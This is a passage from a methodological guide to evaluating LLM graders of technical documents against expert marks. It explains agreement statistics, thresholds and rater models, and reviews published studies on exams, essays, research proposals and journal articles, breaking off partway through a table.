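A designer needs more than the QWKs to decide which repair to try. The signed error and the two standard deviations are enough, and so is a count of how often each grader gives each score.

### Why kappa depends on the documents

Now suppose the engineer marks ten reports from a stronger group and gives five 3s and five 4s. Another LLM grader raises three of the 3s to 4 and lowers two of the 4s to 3. Its exact agreement is 50%, its MAE is 0.5 and its signed error is +0.1, all the same as A's on the first batch. Its QWK is:

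1 − 0.50 / (0.25 + 0.24 + 0.01) = 0

The errors are the same size, but the marks vary much less, so the errors are as large as those random pairing would produce. The low QWK is fair in the sense that this grader cannot tell the 3s from the 4s, but the grader's scores are no further from the engineer's than A's were. QWKs from a mixed first-year class and a shortlist of good research proposals are comparable only if the spread of marks is similar.

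The same thing happens with yes-or-no criteria. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's runs on chemistry exam answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on 27 of 29 answers (93%) for several criteria. Kappa was 0.85 for one of these criteria, which about half of all students in the dataset had met, but 0 for another, which 88% had met. A grader that marked every answer as "met" could have reached the same 93% agreement on the second criterion.

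Some researchers therefore report a second statistic alongside QWK. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) examined graduate students' academic writing in English as a second language, and both human and model scores clustered around their averages. The study added agreement within one point because chance correction can mislead on such scores, but clustering also makes that level of agreement very easy to achieve.

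### Why agreement within one point is usually high

On a three-point scale, a grader that always gives the middle score is never more than one point off. Two graders who pick scores uniformly at random are within one point of each other 78% of the time on a three-point scale, 63% on a four-point scale, 52% on a five-point scale and 28% on a ten-point scale.

CHARM-100, the set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Autorubric, shows how much this matters. It contains no technical documents, but its published tables show every type of error. Four of its six criteria (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity) have four ordered levels.

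Gemini 3 Flash's 85–93% agreement within one level on these criteria sounds reassuring until one compares it with a program that ignores the conversations and always picks the second-highest level. The published label counts show how such a program would do:

| Criterion | Gemini, exact | Gemini, within one level | Always second-highest, within one level | Gemini, QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 58% | 93% | 91% | 0.72 |
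| Satisfaction | 42% | 85% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 40% | 86% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 85% | 81% | 0.63 |

On every criterion, the constant program's rate of agreement within one level comes within two to five percentage points of Gemini's. Its QWK would be 0, so Gemini's scores clearly reflect some information from the conversations, but the rate of agreement within one level barely shows this.

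Gemini's satisfaction scores were also too high, by 0.65 of a level on average. It gave the highest label to 61 conversations, compared with 19 in the reference labels. Of the 28 conversations labelled "somewhat satisfied", it labelled 27 "very satisfied" and none correctly. Like grader B, it was lenient, but its scores were also more spread out than the reference labels because it rarely used the level below the top. Gemini was lenient on factual accuracy too, a yes-or-no criterion, despite 87% exact agreement. It passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate replies and rejected only 2 of the 72 accurate ones. A grader with that pattern would let many errors through in a set of design reports.

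A language model wrote the CHARM-100 conversations and their reference labels, so these results measure agreement with those labels, not with experts. A second round of labelling on 50 conversations agreed with the first fairly well on naturalness (QWK 0.87) and much less well on specificity (0.57). Gemini's low score on specificity may be due as much to the labels as to Gemini.

### How many documents a test needs

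Every statistic from a sample is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Researchers often calculate the range by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their documents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the statistic. After doing this thousands of times, they report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Ten documents are very few for most of the statistics in this section. A's exact agreement of 50% has an interval of about 19% to 81%. Larger samples help slowly. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.70 has these intervals:

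| Documents | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Thirty marked reports are too few to distinguish a mediocre grader from a good one, though marking that many is a lot of work for an engineer. Kappa is also imprecise with small samples. On one chemistry criterion with 32 answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found a kappa of 0.45, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.82. Gemini's kappa averaged 0.62 over all six CHARM-100 criteria, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.79.

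Detecting a consistent bias takes far fewer documents than estimating QWK precisely. Even with ten reports, B's signed error of +0.8 has a rough interval of +0.5 to +1.1, because B makes nearly the same error every time. A designer with a small budget for expert marking can therefore still find out whether a grader is lenient.

Intervals can also be misleadingly narrow. On the chemistry criterion with a kappa of 0, the bootstrap interval ran from 0 to 0. This happens when one side gives every answer the same verdict, since every new sample also produces a kappa of 0. Such an interval doesn't show how the grader would do on a more varied set of answers.

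Another cause is counting judgments instead of documents. If a rubric has ten criteria, thirty reports produce 300 scores, but the ten scores for one report tend to rise and fall together. Rao and Callison-Burch report an interval of 0.53 to 0.64 for all 819 chemistry decisions. It treats each decision as independent, so they call it descriptive. A bootstrap that resamples whole documents, keeping each one's scores together, avoids the problem.

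### Thresholds from educational testing

Testing organisations have to decide when automated scores are good enough to use, and many follow criteria that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study from the American testing organisation ETS, set them out:

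- QWK or correlation between automated scores and human marks of at least 0.70.
- QWK no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, since experts also disagree with each other.
- A standardised mean difference below 0.15 in either direction. This is the signed error divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes it comparable across scales.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, so the automated scoring captures roughly half the variance in the scores and the rest is error. That reasoning fits a correlation better than QWK. B's correlation implies that it shares 92% of its variance with the engineer's marks, but its QWK is only 0.75. There is also no particular reason why half the variance should be enough.

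Texas applied these criteria in its spring 2024 school reading and writing tests, where automated scoring covered about 9.7 million responses. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* also requires exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below that between two human raters. Essays whose final score is the sum of two ratings have no comparable figure for human agreement, so Texas requires a QWK of 0.70 for them instead. Texas could check such limits fairly precisely because it had more than ten times as much data as most people who grade design reports will ever have. Its test sample had 800 responses for one fifth-grade question and 3,462 for a ninth-grade question.

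On the ten design reports, A and B both pass the 0.70 threshold. The standardised mean difference is about 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so the third criterion rejects B. Neither of these criteria detects A's compression, because A's mean is nearly right. Anyone who adopts these thresholds for technical documents should add a comparison of standard deviations.

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), the statistic in the ETS study's title, does penalise compression. It measures how much better the automated scores predict a document's true score (the average that many human raters would give) than guessing the overall average for every document. If the engineer's marks contained no error, A would get 1 − 0.50/1.56 = 0.68 and B would get 1 − 0.80/1.56 = 0.49. Unlike QWK, PRMSE doesn't fall just because the human marks are unreliable, but estimating it requires some documents marked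 by at least two people. It also has no accepted threshold and can conflict sharply with the older statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a QWK of 0.86, a standardised mean difference of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25.

Many studies use verbal labels instead of a single threshold. The most common ones, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without supporting evidence, include "moderate" for a kappa of 0.41–0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61–0.80. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) describe the choice of threshold as "rather arbitrary". They associate 0.70 with high-stakes tests and use a version of the Landis and Koch labels for their low-stakes science questions.

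How much a grader's errors matter also depends on how its scores are used. If a design report needs a 4 to pass, A passes exactly the four reports that the engineer passes, and B passes seven. If the pass mark is 3, the engineer passes seven reports, and A and B each pass nine. A is useless for awarding a prize to every report with a 5.

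## Expert graders as the standard of comparison

QWK, MAE and the other agreement statistics measure how close an LLM grader comes to the human marks, even if those marks are poor. Experts often disagree about the same piece of work, and Eckes (2023), in *Introduction to Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, warns that the result then depends largely on who rated it. An LLM grader that copied one expert perfectly would also copy that expert's chance errors and marking habits, so what agreement shows depends on why the experts disagree.

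### Noise, severity and interpretation

Suppose a second water engineer gives the extract on aeration a 2, where the first gave it a 3. The difference may be noise, if the second engineer hesitated between the two scores and might choose a 3 next week. It may be a difference in severity, if the second engineer marks almost everything lower than the first. Or the two may interpret the criterion differently. One thinks nobody can justify aeration without knowing the pH, while the other counts the missing pH as one gap among several. Both readings are reasonable because the level descriptors don't mention water chemistry.

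A single pair of scores can't show which explanation is right. To estimate noise, the designer of an LLM grader can have the second engineer mark the same reports again a few weeks later, without seeing the old marks. Comparing the engineers' averages over many reports shows severity only if the gap is similar on most of them. If the engineers agree on eight of ten reports, and the second engineer scores the other two lower by two points because they lack a pH value, the averages differ by 0.4. That looks like mild severity, although the engineers disagree about a single requirement.

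Graders can differ more in severity than the work differs in quality. *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, which studied practical medical exams rather than documents, estimated the severity of 862 examiners and the ability of 17,604 candidates. On a 12-point scale, the standard deviation was 0.96 for examiner severity and 0.71 for candidate ability.

### Averaging, adjudication and rater models

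Averaging experts' scores works best on random error. If each expert's error has variance v and the errors are independent, the average of n experts has an error variance of v/n, so averaging four experts halves the typical error. Averaging removes differences in severity only if the same experts mark every document. If reports go to different pairs, some teams will still get two strict engineers. When experts interpret a criterion differently, the average can be a score that nobody would defend. If one engineer gives a report a 2 because it has no pH value and the other gives it a 4 because the cost comparison is thorough, an average of 3 reflects neither interpretation.

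In adjudication, when two experts' scores differ by more than a set amount, a third expert decides the case or the two discuss it until they agree. This works well for differences of interpretation, provided that someone then writes the decision into the rubric. Otherwise the experts will have the same disagreement over the next report. Adjudication does little to correct severity when both experts are strict, because their scores match and nobody reviews them.

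Rater models estimate severity and remove it. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries:

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the document, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Suppose a report has a quality of 1.0, the criterion a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 a difficulty of 0.3. For a lenient engineer with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a strict engineer with a severity of +0.5, the right-hand side is 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

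After fitting the model, a researcher can calculate each document's expected score from a grader of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calls this a fair average and uses it for essays by language learners. The correction matters most when different pairs of graders mark different documents, as *A short questionnaire to assess pediatric resident’s competencies* points out. It also requires some overlap in the documents that graders mark. If one engineer marks only the morning class and another only the afternoon class, lower marks in the afternoon could be due to a stricter engineer or weaker reports.

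The basic model assumes that each grader is equally strict with every document. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, which fitted such a model to 142,030 marks by 1,259 medical examiners, stresses that the model cannot include interactions, such as an examiner being strict only with certain candidates. A rule about pH is this kind of interaction, because it lowers the marks of only some reports. Its effect would appear in the model partly as severity and partly as unexplained error.

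An LLM can be included in the statistical model as one more grader. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the LLM was the most lenient scorer on both tasks, an older machine-learning system was the strictest, and the human raters were in between. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed LLMs on a scale fitted to human ratings of hate speech and found that all of them flagged content more readily than the median human. Neither study used technical documents, so the direction of the bias may be different for them, but the method still applies. When several experts share the marking, it has an advantage over signed error, which also depends on which expert marked which report.

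### The human floor

Researchers compare an LLM grader's error with the human floor, which is the average disagreement between two expert graders of the same documents. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, calculated a human floor of 2.61 points out of 35 for total scores on a computer-vision exam that two people had graded independently. This comparison favours the LLM, so a mean absolute error below 2.61 doesn't show that an LLM grades at least as well as a person.

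The reason is that studies usually compare the LLM with the average of the two experts, which is less noisy than either expert alone. Suppose all errors are independent and average zero, each expert's error has variance v, and the LLM's has variance s. Then:

variance of (expert 1 − expert 2) = v + v = 2v

variance of (LLM − average of the experts) = s + v/2

The LLM reaches the floor when s + v/2 = 2v, which gives s = 1.5v. Its error variance can be 50% higher than an expert's, and its typical error 22% larger, before it does worse than the floor. The last column of this table also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution:

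| LLM grader | Error variance | Variance of difference from experts' average | MAE as a share of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.5v | 50% |
| As noisy as one expert | v | 1.5v | 87% |
| Noisier than an expert | 1.5v | 2v | 100% |

On the computer-vision exam, an LLM exactly as noisy as one grader would have an MAE of about 2.26, well below the floor of 2.61. The test becomes even easier for the LLM if its grades are compared with the average of more experts while the floor remains the disagreement between two. With five experts, the LLM's error variance could reach 1.8v, or 1.8 times that of a single grader, before its MAE exceeded the floor.

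Differences in severity also make the floor easier to reach. If one engineer always marks a full point lower than the other, the mean squared difference between them rises from 2v to 2v + 1, while an LLM whose scores fall midway between theirs has no such penalty. Pooling the pairs of graders also hides differences between pairs. On the computer-vision exam, ten fixed pairs each graded about 57 students, and the average disagreement within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. An LLM with an MAE of 2.5 would beat the pooled floor but could be far less consistent than the best pair.

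### Tests that compare like with like

Habibullah and colleagues corrected for this with a paired third-grader test, which compares the LLM with each expert separately. For every document, it calculates:

d = ½ (|LLM − expert 1| + |LLM − expert 2|) − |expert 1 − expert 2|

If the experts give a report 3 and 4 and the LLM gives it 3, d is ½(0 + 1) − 1 = −0.5. If the LLM gives it 2, d is ½(1 + 2) − 1 = +0.5. The researcher averages d over all documents and calculates a 95% confidence interval. An interval entirely below zero means that the LLM disagrees with the experts less than they disagree with each other, and one entirely above zero means the opposite. In the simple model, the difference between the LLM and one expert has variance s + v, so when s = v, the LLM disagrees with the experts as much, on average, as they disagree with each other.

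The correction can change the conclusion about a grader. On the computer-vision exam, GPT-5.5 with a neutral prompt had an MAE of 2.43, below the floor, but its average d was +0.19, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.41. This is consistent with the model grading as well as a person or slightly worse. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove equality, since a small enough sample will nearly always produce one.

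The test has a weakness when experts disagree for good reasons. If two experts score a report 2 and 4, any LLM score from 2 to 4 gives a d of −1. An LLM that avoids extreme scores will often fall between two experts with opposite readings and look more reliable than either.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares an LLM with three or more experts who mark the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether that expert or the LLM is closer to the remaining ones. If the remaining experts give a report 3 and 4, the excluded expert gives it 2 and the LLM gives it 3, the LLM wins that report. Ties count for both sides. The LLM beats an expert if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin. It passes the test if it beats at least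 half of the experts.

The margin allows for the higher cost of human marking, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the humans are experts. This is generous, because an LLM could be closer on 30% of reports, tied on 25% and further away on 45%, and still beat the expert if the sample was large enough. A pass therefore means that the LLM is good enough for its price. Calderon and colleagues also prove that on numerical scales, the best possible judge under their test gives every item the average of the human scores, so the test also rewards middle scores. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on judgments of colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Because results can differ by criterion, a designer should run the test separately on "justifies the chosen method" and "calculations are correct".

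Few projects can have the same three experts mark every report. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not require this, although every item still needs three human scores. The procedure repeatedly draws a sample of items, replaces one of each item's three human scores with the LLM's score, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the test allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by up to 10%, so if the experts' alpha is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56 when the LLM's scores are included. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

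In 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, LLMs passed the test 35% of the time with one standard prompting method. They passed 47% of the time if a pass with any of up to five methods counted, but that gives each model several attempts. None of the datasets consisted of technical reports. One image dataset had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

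When experts disagree heavily, the test by Calderon and colleagues becomes hard for any LLM to win, while AltRA-Test becomes easier to pass because its margin grows with the disagreement. A simulated grader that answered at random began to pass AltRA-Test once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which is still very low for marks that decide whether a report passes. An LLM can also pass by siding with the majority. On one set of safety ratings, four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Similarly, if four engineers on a panel care mostly about cost and two care mostly about reliability, an LLM could pass by agreeing with the four.

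### Standards that experts do not write down

Experts can agree closely with each other because they share expectations that the rubric leaves out. An LLM given only the rubric will then disagree with all of them. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2025) describes a deliberate example of this from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote a persuasive letter against either a tax or a ban on automation, which a minimum-wage increase in San Francisco could speed up. The letter has to apply technical concepts correctly, although it is not a technical report.

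Students saw a general rubric, which required, for example, that a letter define the relevant economic concepts correctly. The instructor kept it incomplete so that students would not just follow a checklist. A private rubric had 20 specific items, such as stating that a ban is a quota of zero and that labour and automation are substitutes. Eleven models wrote feedback on 100 letters using only the general rubric, and the researchers compared this feedback with the instructors' feedback on the private items. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 35.0, where 100 would be a perfect match.

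Most of these models came out in 2024 and the newest in early 2025. The researchers chose the letters with the longest instructor feedback, which probably made the task harder. More importantly, the score doesn't distinguish between a model that overlooked a problem in the letter and one that saw the problem but didn't know the instructor cared about it. A model could also lose credit for pointing out a real problem that the instructor hadn't mentioned. Private standards aren't always right. One published item requires letters to state that firms have lower production costs after the wage increase, while another attributes a fall in supply to higher input prices.

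Someone who wants an LLM to grade like the instructor should give it the private rubric. A designer can check whether a rubric is complete by also giving it to a qualified engineer from outside the course. If the engineer disagrees with the regular graders in the same places as the LLM, the graders probably know something that the rubric leaves out.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently documents would get the same scores from another grader or on another day. Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on the scores, but the scores would show little about how well a pupil writes. An AI that scored essays only by their length would also give highly reproducible scores.

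Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, which sells AI-assisted assessment. In their data, AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, which is evidence of reliability. As evidence of validity, they report that two people agree on which piece of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. This evidence is useful, but the agreement could arise because people and models both prefer longer pieces. The AI judges' scores also rise with pupils' age, as they should, but so does the length of pupils' writing.

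A fairly reliable total score can reward something narrower than good writing, as Park and Han (2026) show in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*. Their Korean study analysed scores for 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature graded the essays using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' essays 53.44.

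Two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. All 72 ratings of LLM essays gave the maximum score for spelling, and 70 gave the maximum for register. The students had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, but the graders agreed little on these three criteria. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three graders was 0.82 for the total score, 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The total-score figure alone would give the false impression that the graders agreed about quality in general.

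Six student essays are too few to support conclusions about students or models in general. The graders had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. Still, weights affect totals in the same way in any rubric. This one gave half of its points to expression, while the official framework it drew on gave 10 out of 45. If a rubric for design reports gave as much weight to clear prose, the fluent extract on aeration could score well without a pH value. An LLM grader could closely match such totals by judging the prose, and its QWK would not show that it had failed to assess the engineering.

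### Expert marks as a target and as evidence

Expert marks are a good target for several reasons. Omar and colleagues note that many judgments have no separate correct answer, and human judgment defines the right label. For example, whether a comparison of two filtration methods is thorough enough depends on what competent engineers require of each other. Students and applicants can also fairly expect to be graded by the standard that the institution's own experts apply, and this year's marks should mean the same as last year's. Finally, a designer who assumes the LLM is right whenever its marks differ from the experts' will never find its errors.

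But some marks are clearly mistakes. In nine of the 1,038 records from the second computer-science exam, one grader gave a zero and the other gave a nonzero mark. Christodoulou, who reviews the biggest disagreements between people and AI judges after every assessment, finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. Errors that experts share are harder to find. If both engineers overlook the missing pH, they agree, and an LLM that notices it will look worse on every test described here. Experts can also change their criteria while marking.

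Which position is stronger depends on the criterion. Whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so expert marks for correctness are evidence that a designer can check and overrule. For justification, the best available target is the shared judgment of several experts, corrected for differences in how severely they grade. When experts read a criterion in two defensible ways, averaging their marks hides the choice between those readings. Whoever is responsible for the rubric has to make that choice, such as whether a missing pH rules out a score of 3, and write it into the descriptors before anyone measures the LLM's agreement with the experts.

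A blind review can then check both the experts' scores and the LLM's. A third engineer receives the reports on which the scores differ most, along with both scores, and decides which fits the descriptors better without knowing which came from the LLM. The batch should also include some reports on which the expert and the LLM agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

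## How closely language models match expert graders

In the best published results, a language model agrees with two expert graders more closely than they agree with each other, but in the worst, its ranking of the documents is almost unrelated to theirs. The good results mostly come from work with checkable parts and a reference solution, such as code, while the poor ones come from essays, on which experts often disagree with each other too. None of the studies described here covers engineering design reports, requirements or software documentation, so anyone grading those has to judge which of the tested kinds of work they most resemble.

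### Two computer-science exams

Habibullah and colleagues tested LLM graders on two practical exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning. The 570 computer-vision students submitted notebooks, files that combine code with its output and written comments. Their exam was worth 35 points and asked them to adapt an existing image classifier, build one from scratch, and write a program that labels the regions of an image. In the machine-learning exam, 1,038 students from another course answered three questions worth about 65 points. Two people independently marked every submission. Like reports, notebooks are long, technical and often partly right.

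The researchers tried 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the first exam and 162 on the second. Their standard prompt contained one question with its rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the items to score and the student's notebook. The models read the code but did not run it.

Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt came closest to the graders on the computer-vision exam. Its totals differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64 points, against a human floor of 2.61. The floor is an easy test, but Gemini also passed the paired test, which compares it with each grader separately. On average, it disagreed with a grader by 0.54 points less than the graders disagreed with each other (interval 0.36 to 0.71).

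If all errors were independent, an MAE of 1.64 would mean that Gemini's error variance was about 30% of a single grader's. The true figure may be higher, because the calculation can't include bugs that the model and both graders overlooked. Picking the best of 171 combinations also makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the second exam supports it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro having an MAE of 3.40 against a floor of 5.13.

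Other models did less well. Claude Opus 5 was significantly worse than a human grader on the computer-vision exam, with an MAE of 3.54, but it beat the floor on the machine-learning exam, with an MAE of 4.37. With neutral prompts, none of the 17 open-weight models beat the floor on the computer-vision exam, and their MAEs ranged from 2.85 to 7.49.

### How a strict preamble broke the open models

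The neutral prompt began by describing the model as a strict but fair teaching assistant. Habibullah and colleagues replaced this with a preamble that an impatient instructor might write. It described the model as a harsh teaching assistant and instructed it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or buggy work and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

On the computer-vision exam, this pushed 14 of the 17 open models above an MAE of 8, the researchers' limit for usable grading and about three times the human floor. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B both gave an average score of 0.00 out of 35. Larger size did not reliably prevent the problem, as GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an MAE of 21.

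The word "harsh" caused little of the increase in error. In a test on three models, the sentence containing it changed the MAE by less than two points on its own, while adding the two instructions about withholding credit raised the MAE to between 20 and 26. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. When the preamble said "fair" instead of "harsh" but kept both instructions, Mistral still had an MAE of 25.

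One possible explanation is that the ban contradicts a rubric that awards partial credit. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had explanations listing partial credit. But removing the breakdown of scorable items, which should have reduced the conflict, made the collapse worse in all five model families tested. The cause remains unclear, but a designer can easily detect the failure by counting the zeros before releasing any scores.

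On the machine-learning exam, the same preamble made ten open models worse and improved the other seven. Four of the ten left the usable range, which ended at an MAE of 15.7 on that exam's longer scale. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models had graded this exam too generously, and the largest, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had overmarked by 9.5 points on average. The harsh wording cancelled part of that generosity but did not make the models better at finding mistakes. On an exam they had not graded generously, it would only have added an error.

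Commercial models coped better:

| Model | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine-learning exam, neutral | Machine-learning exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
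| *Human floor* | *2.61* | *2.61* | *5.13* | *5.13* |

None of the models left the usable range under the strict preamble, but GPT-5.5 went from beating the floor on the first exam to missing it by a wide margin. A lenient preamble pushed Flash-Lite out of the range on the machine-learning exam, with an MAE of 17.86. An instructor who edits a prompt after testing it therefore can't assume that the test results still apply.

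### Fine-tuning on the graders' own marks

Habibullah and colleagues also trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on the human marks. They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. For each student and question, the target was the average of the two graders' scores. The training set contained about 3,900 such examples from 80% of the students on both exams, and the researchers tested the models on the other 20%. The table shows the average MAE of the five models:

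| Training | Vision exam | Machine-learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| The other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| The same exam only | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| Both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| *Human floor for these students* | *2.83* | *5.19* |

After training on both exams, all five models did about equally well, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had started worst on both. In nine of the ten model-exam pairings, the paired test showed that the models agreed with the graders significantly better than another grader would, and in the tenth they did no worse.

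Training also largely removed the models' sensitivity to harsh wording. On the vision exam, the strict preamble raised the MAE of the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 4.06 to 23.81. After training on both exams, none of three harsh preambles raised any model's MAE by more than 0.32, though a lenient preamble still raised one model's MAE by 1.81.

The students in the test set had answered the same questions as those in the training set. The row for training on the other exam is a better guide to results on a new assignment, and there the average model still fell below the floor. Both exams also came from one university. A course that sets a new design project every year may never collect thousands of marks on one task, and the results of a model trained on last year's reports would be closer to the second row of the table than the fourth.

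### Essays from four universities

Essays are not technical documents, but two studies of them show how LLM graders behave without a reference solution. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared models with the official marks of 761 undergraduate psychology essays from 87 assignments at three British universities. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the essays out of 100. OpRaise tried 27 prompts for each model, which varied the detail of the rubric, the information about how marks are usually distributed, and whether the model scored the essay as a whole or by criterion. It then combined the three models' marks in a weighted average:

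| University | Essays | Same degree band | MAE | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A degree band is one of the five classes of British degree, from a First to a fail. OpRaise concludes that the models were not yet good enough, even though the QWK at Cambridge was close to the level expected between two human markers. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, had outperformed human graders on the computer-vision exam, so a weak model cannot be the whole explanation for the shortfall. The OpRaise figures are probably slightly too high, because they include the 153 essays used to choose the prompts.

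The second study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), found even weaker agreement. It used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the same essays through ChatGPT's ordinary web interface, each with four prompting procedures. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026.

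The models' mean marks were fairly close to the human mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 points below it to 7.3 above. But on single essays, the models' overall marks were up to 24 points lower or 21 points higher than the academic's. For every extra point the academic gave, the models' marks rose by only 0.038 points. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. A student would therefore learn almost nothing from either model's mark about whether an essay was weak or excellent.

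### Research proposals and journal articles

Research proposals are closer to the technical documents that people want to grade, but the human marks are less reliable. Zyska and colleagues had two instructors score each of 55 draft proposals by bachelor's students on 36 criteria. The drafts were about 530 words long, and an instructor took one to two hours to grade one and write feedback. The instructors had studied shared guidelines and discussed example cases, but the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20. It was 0.36 for the project schedule, 0.18 for the methodology and 0.11 for the motivation. Alpha exaggerates the disagreement on the criteria where nearly all proposals got the same score, but the instructors clearly disagreed about the content.

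Zyska and colleagues therefore relied little on ordinary agreement statistics. When human marks are this uncertain, a model can agree with the majority mark as well as people agree with each other and still not grade like them. The team instead used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how closely the distribution of a model's scores matched the instructors'. GPT 5.2 came closest and the open model Qwen 3 was furthest away, but GPT 5.2 was among the worst of the seven models at scoring the students' peer reviews in the same course. The divergence measures whether a model distributes its scores as instructors do, but not how far a particular student's total would be off.

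Expert marks for published papers are hard to find. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, expert panels score research from one to four stars to determine public funding, but the organisers deleted the scores of individual articles from the 2021 round. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, used two substitutes for expert scores on 2,780 articles in medicine, health and the life sciences: the average score of the department that submitted the article, and scores by Thelwall, who is not an expert in these fields. The models saw only titles and abstracts.

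The study reports only rank correlations, because the models' scores cluster around one value and rarely match the star rating. Earlier studies had found that the larger commercial models' scores correlated moderately with expert scores. Open models with about 30 billion parameters did roughly as well as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a model with one billion did much worse. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage. Averaging five scores from identical requests raised the correlation in all 16 comparisons.

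Using department averages lowers these correlations, because good departments also submit weak papers. It could also raise them if a model recognises the topics or style of a prestigious department. Thelwall and Mohammadi left out the full texts partly because earlier research had found similar correlations with and without them. That is a concern if models are used to judge rigour, since most of the evidence for rigour is in the methods and results. A model that does no better with those sections may be scoring the topic and the claimed importance of the work.

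### Why the results differ

Comparing these studies with each other is difficult because the documents, models and human graders all differ. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested the same group of models on several kinds of physics work. Without a reference solution, the rank correlations with human marks were:

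| Work | Number | Human marks | Rank correlation, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
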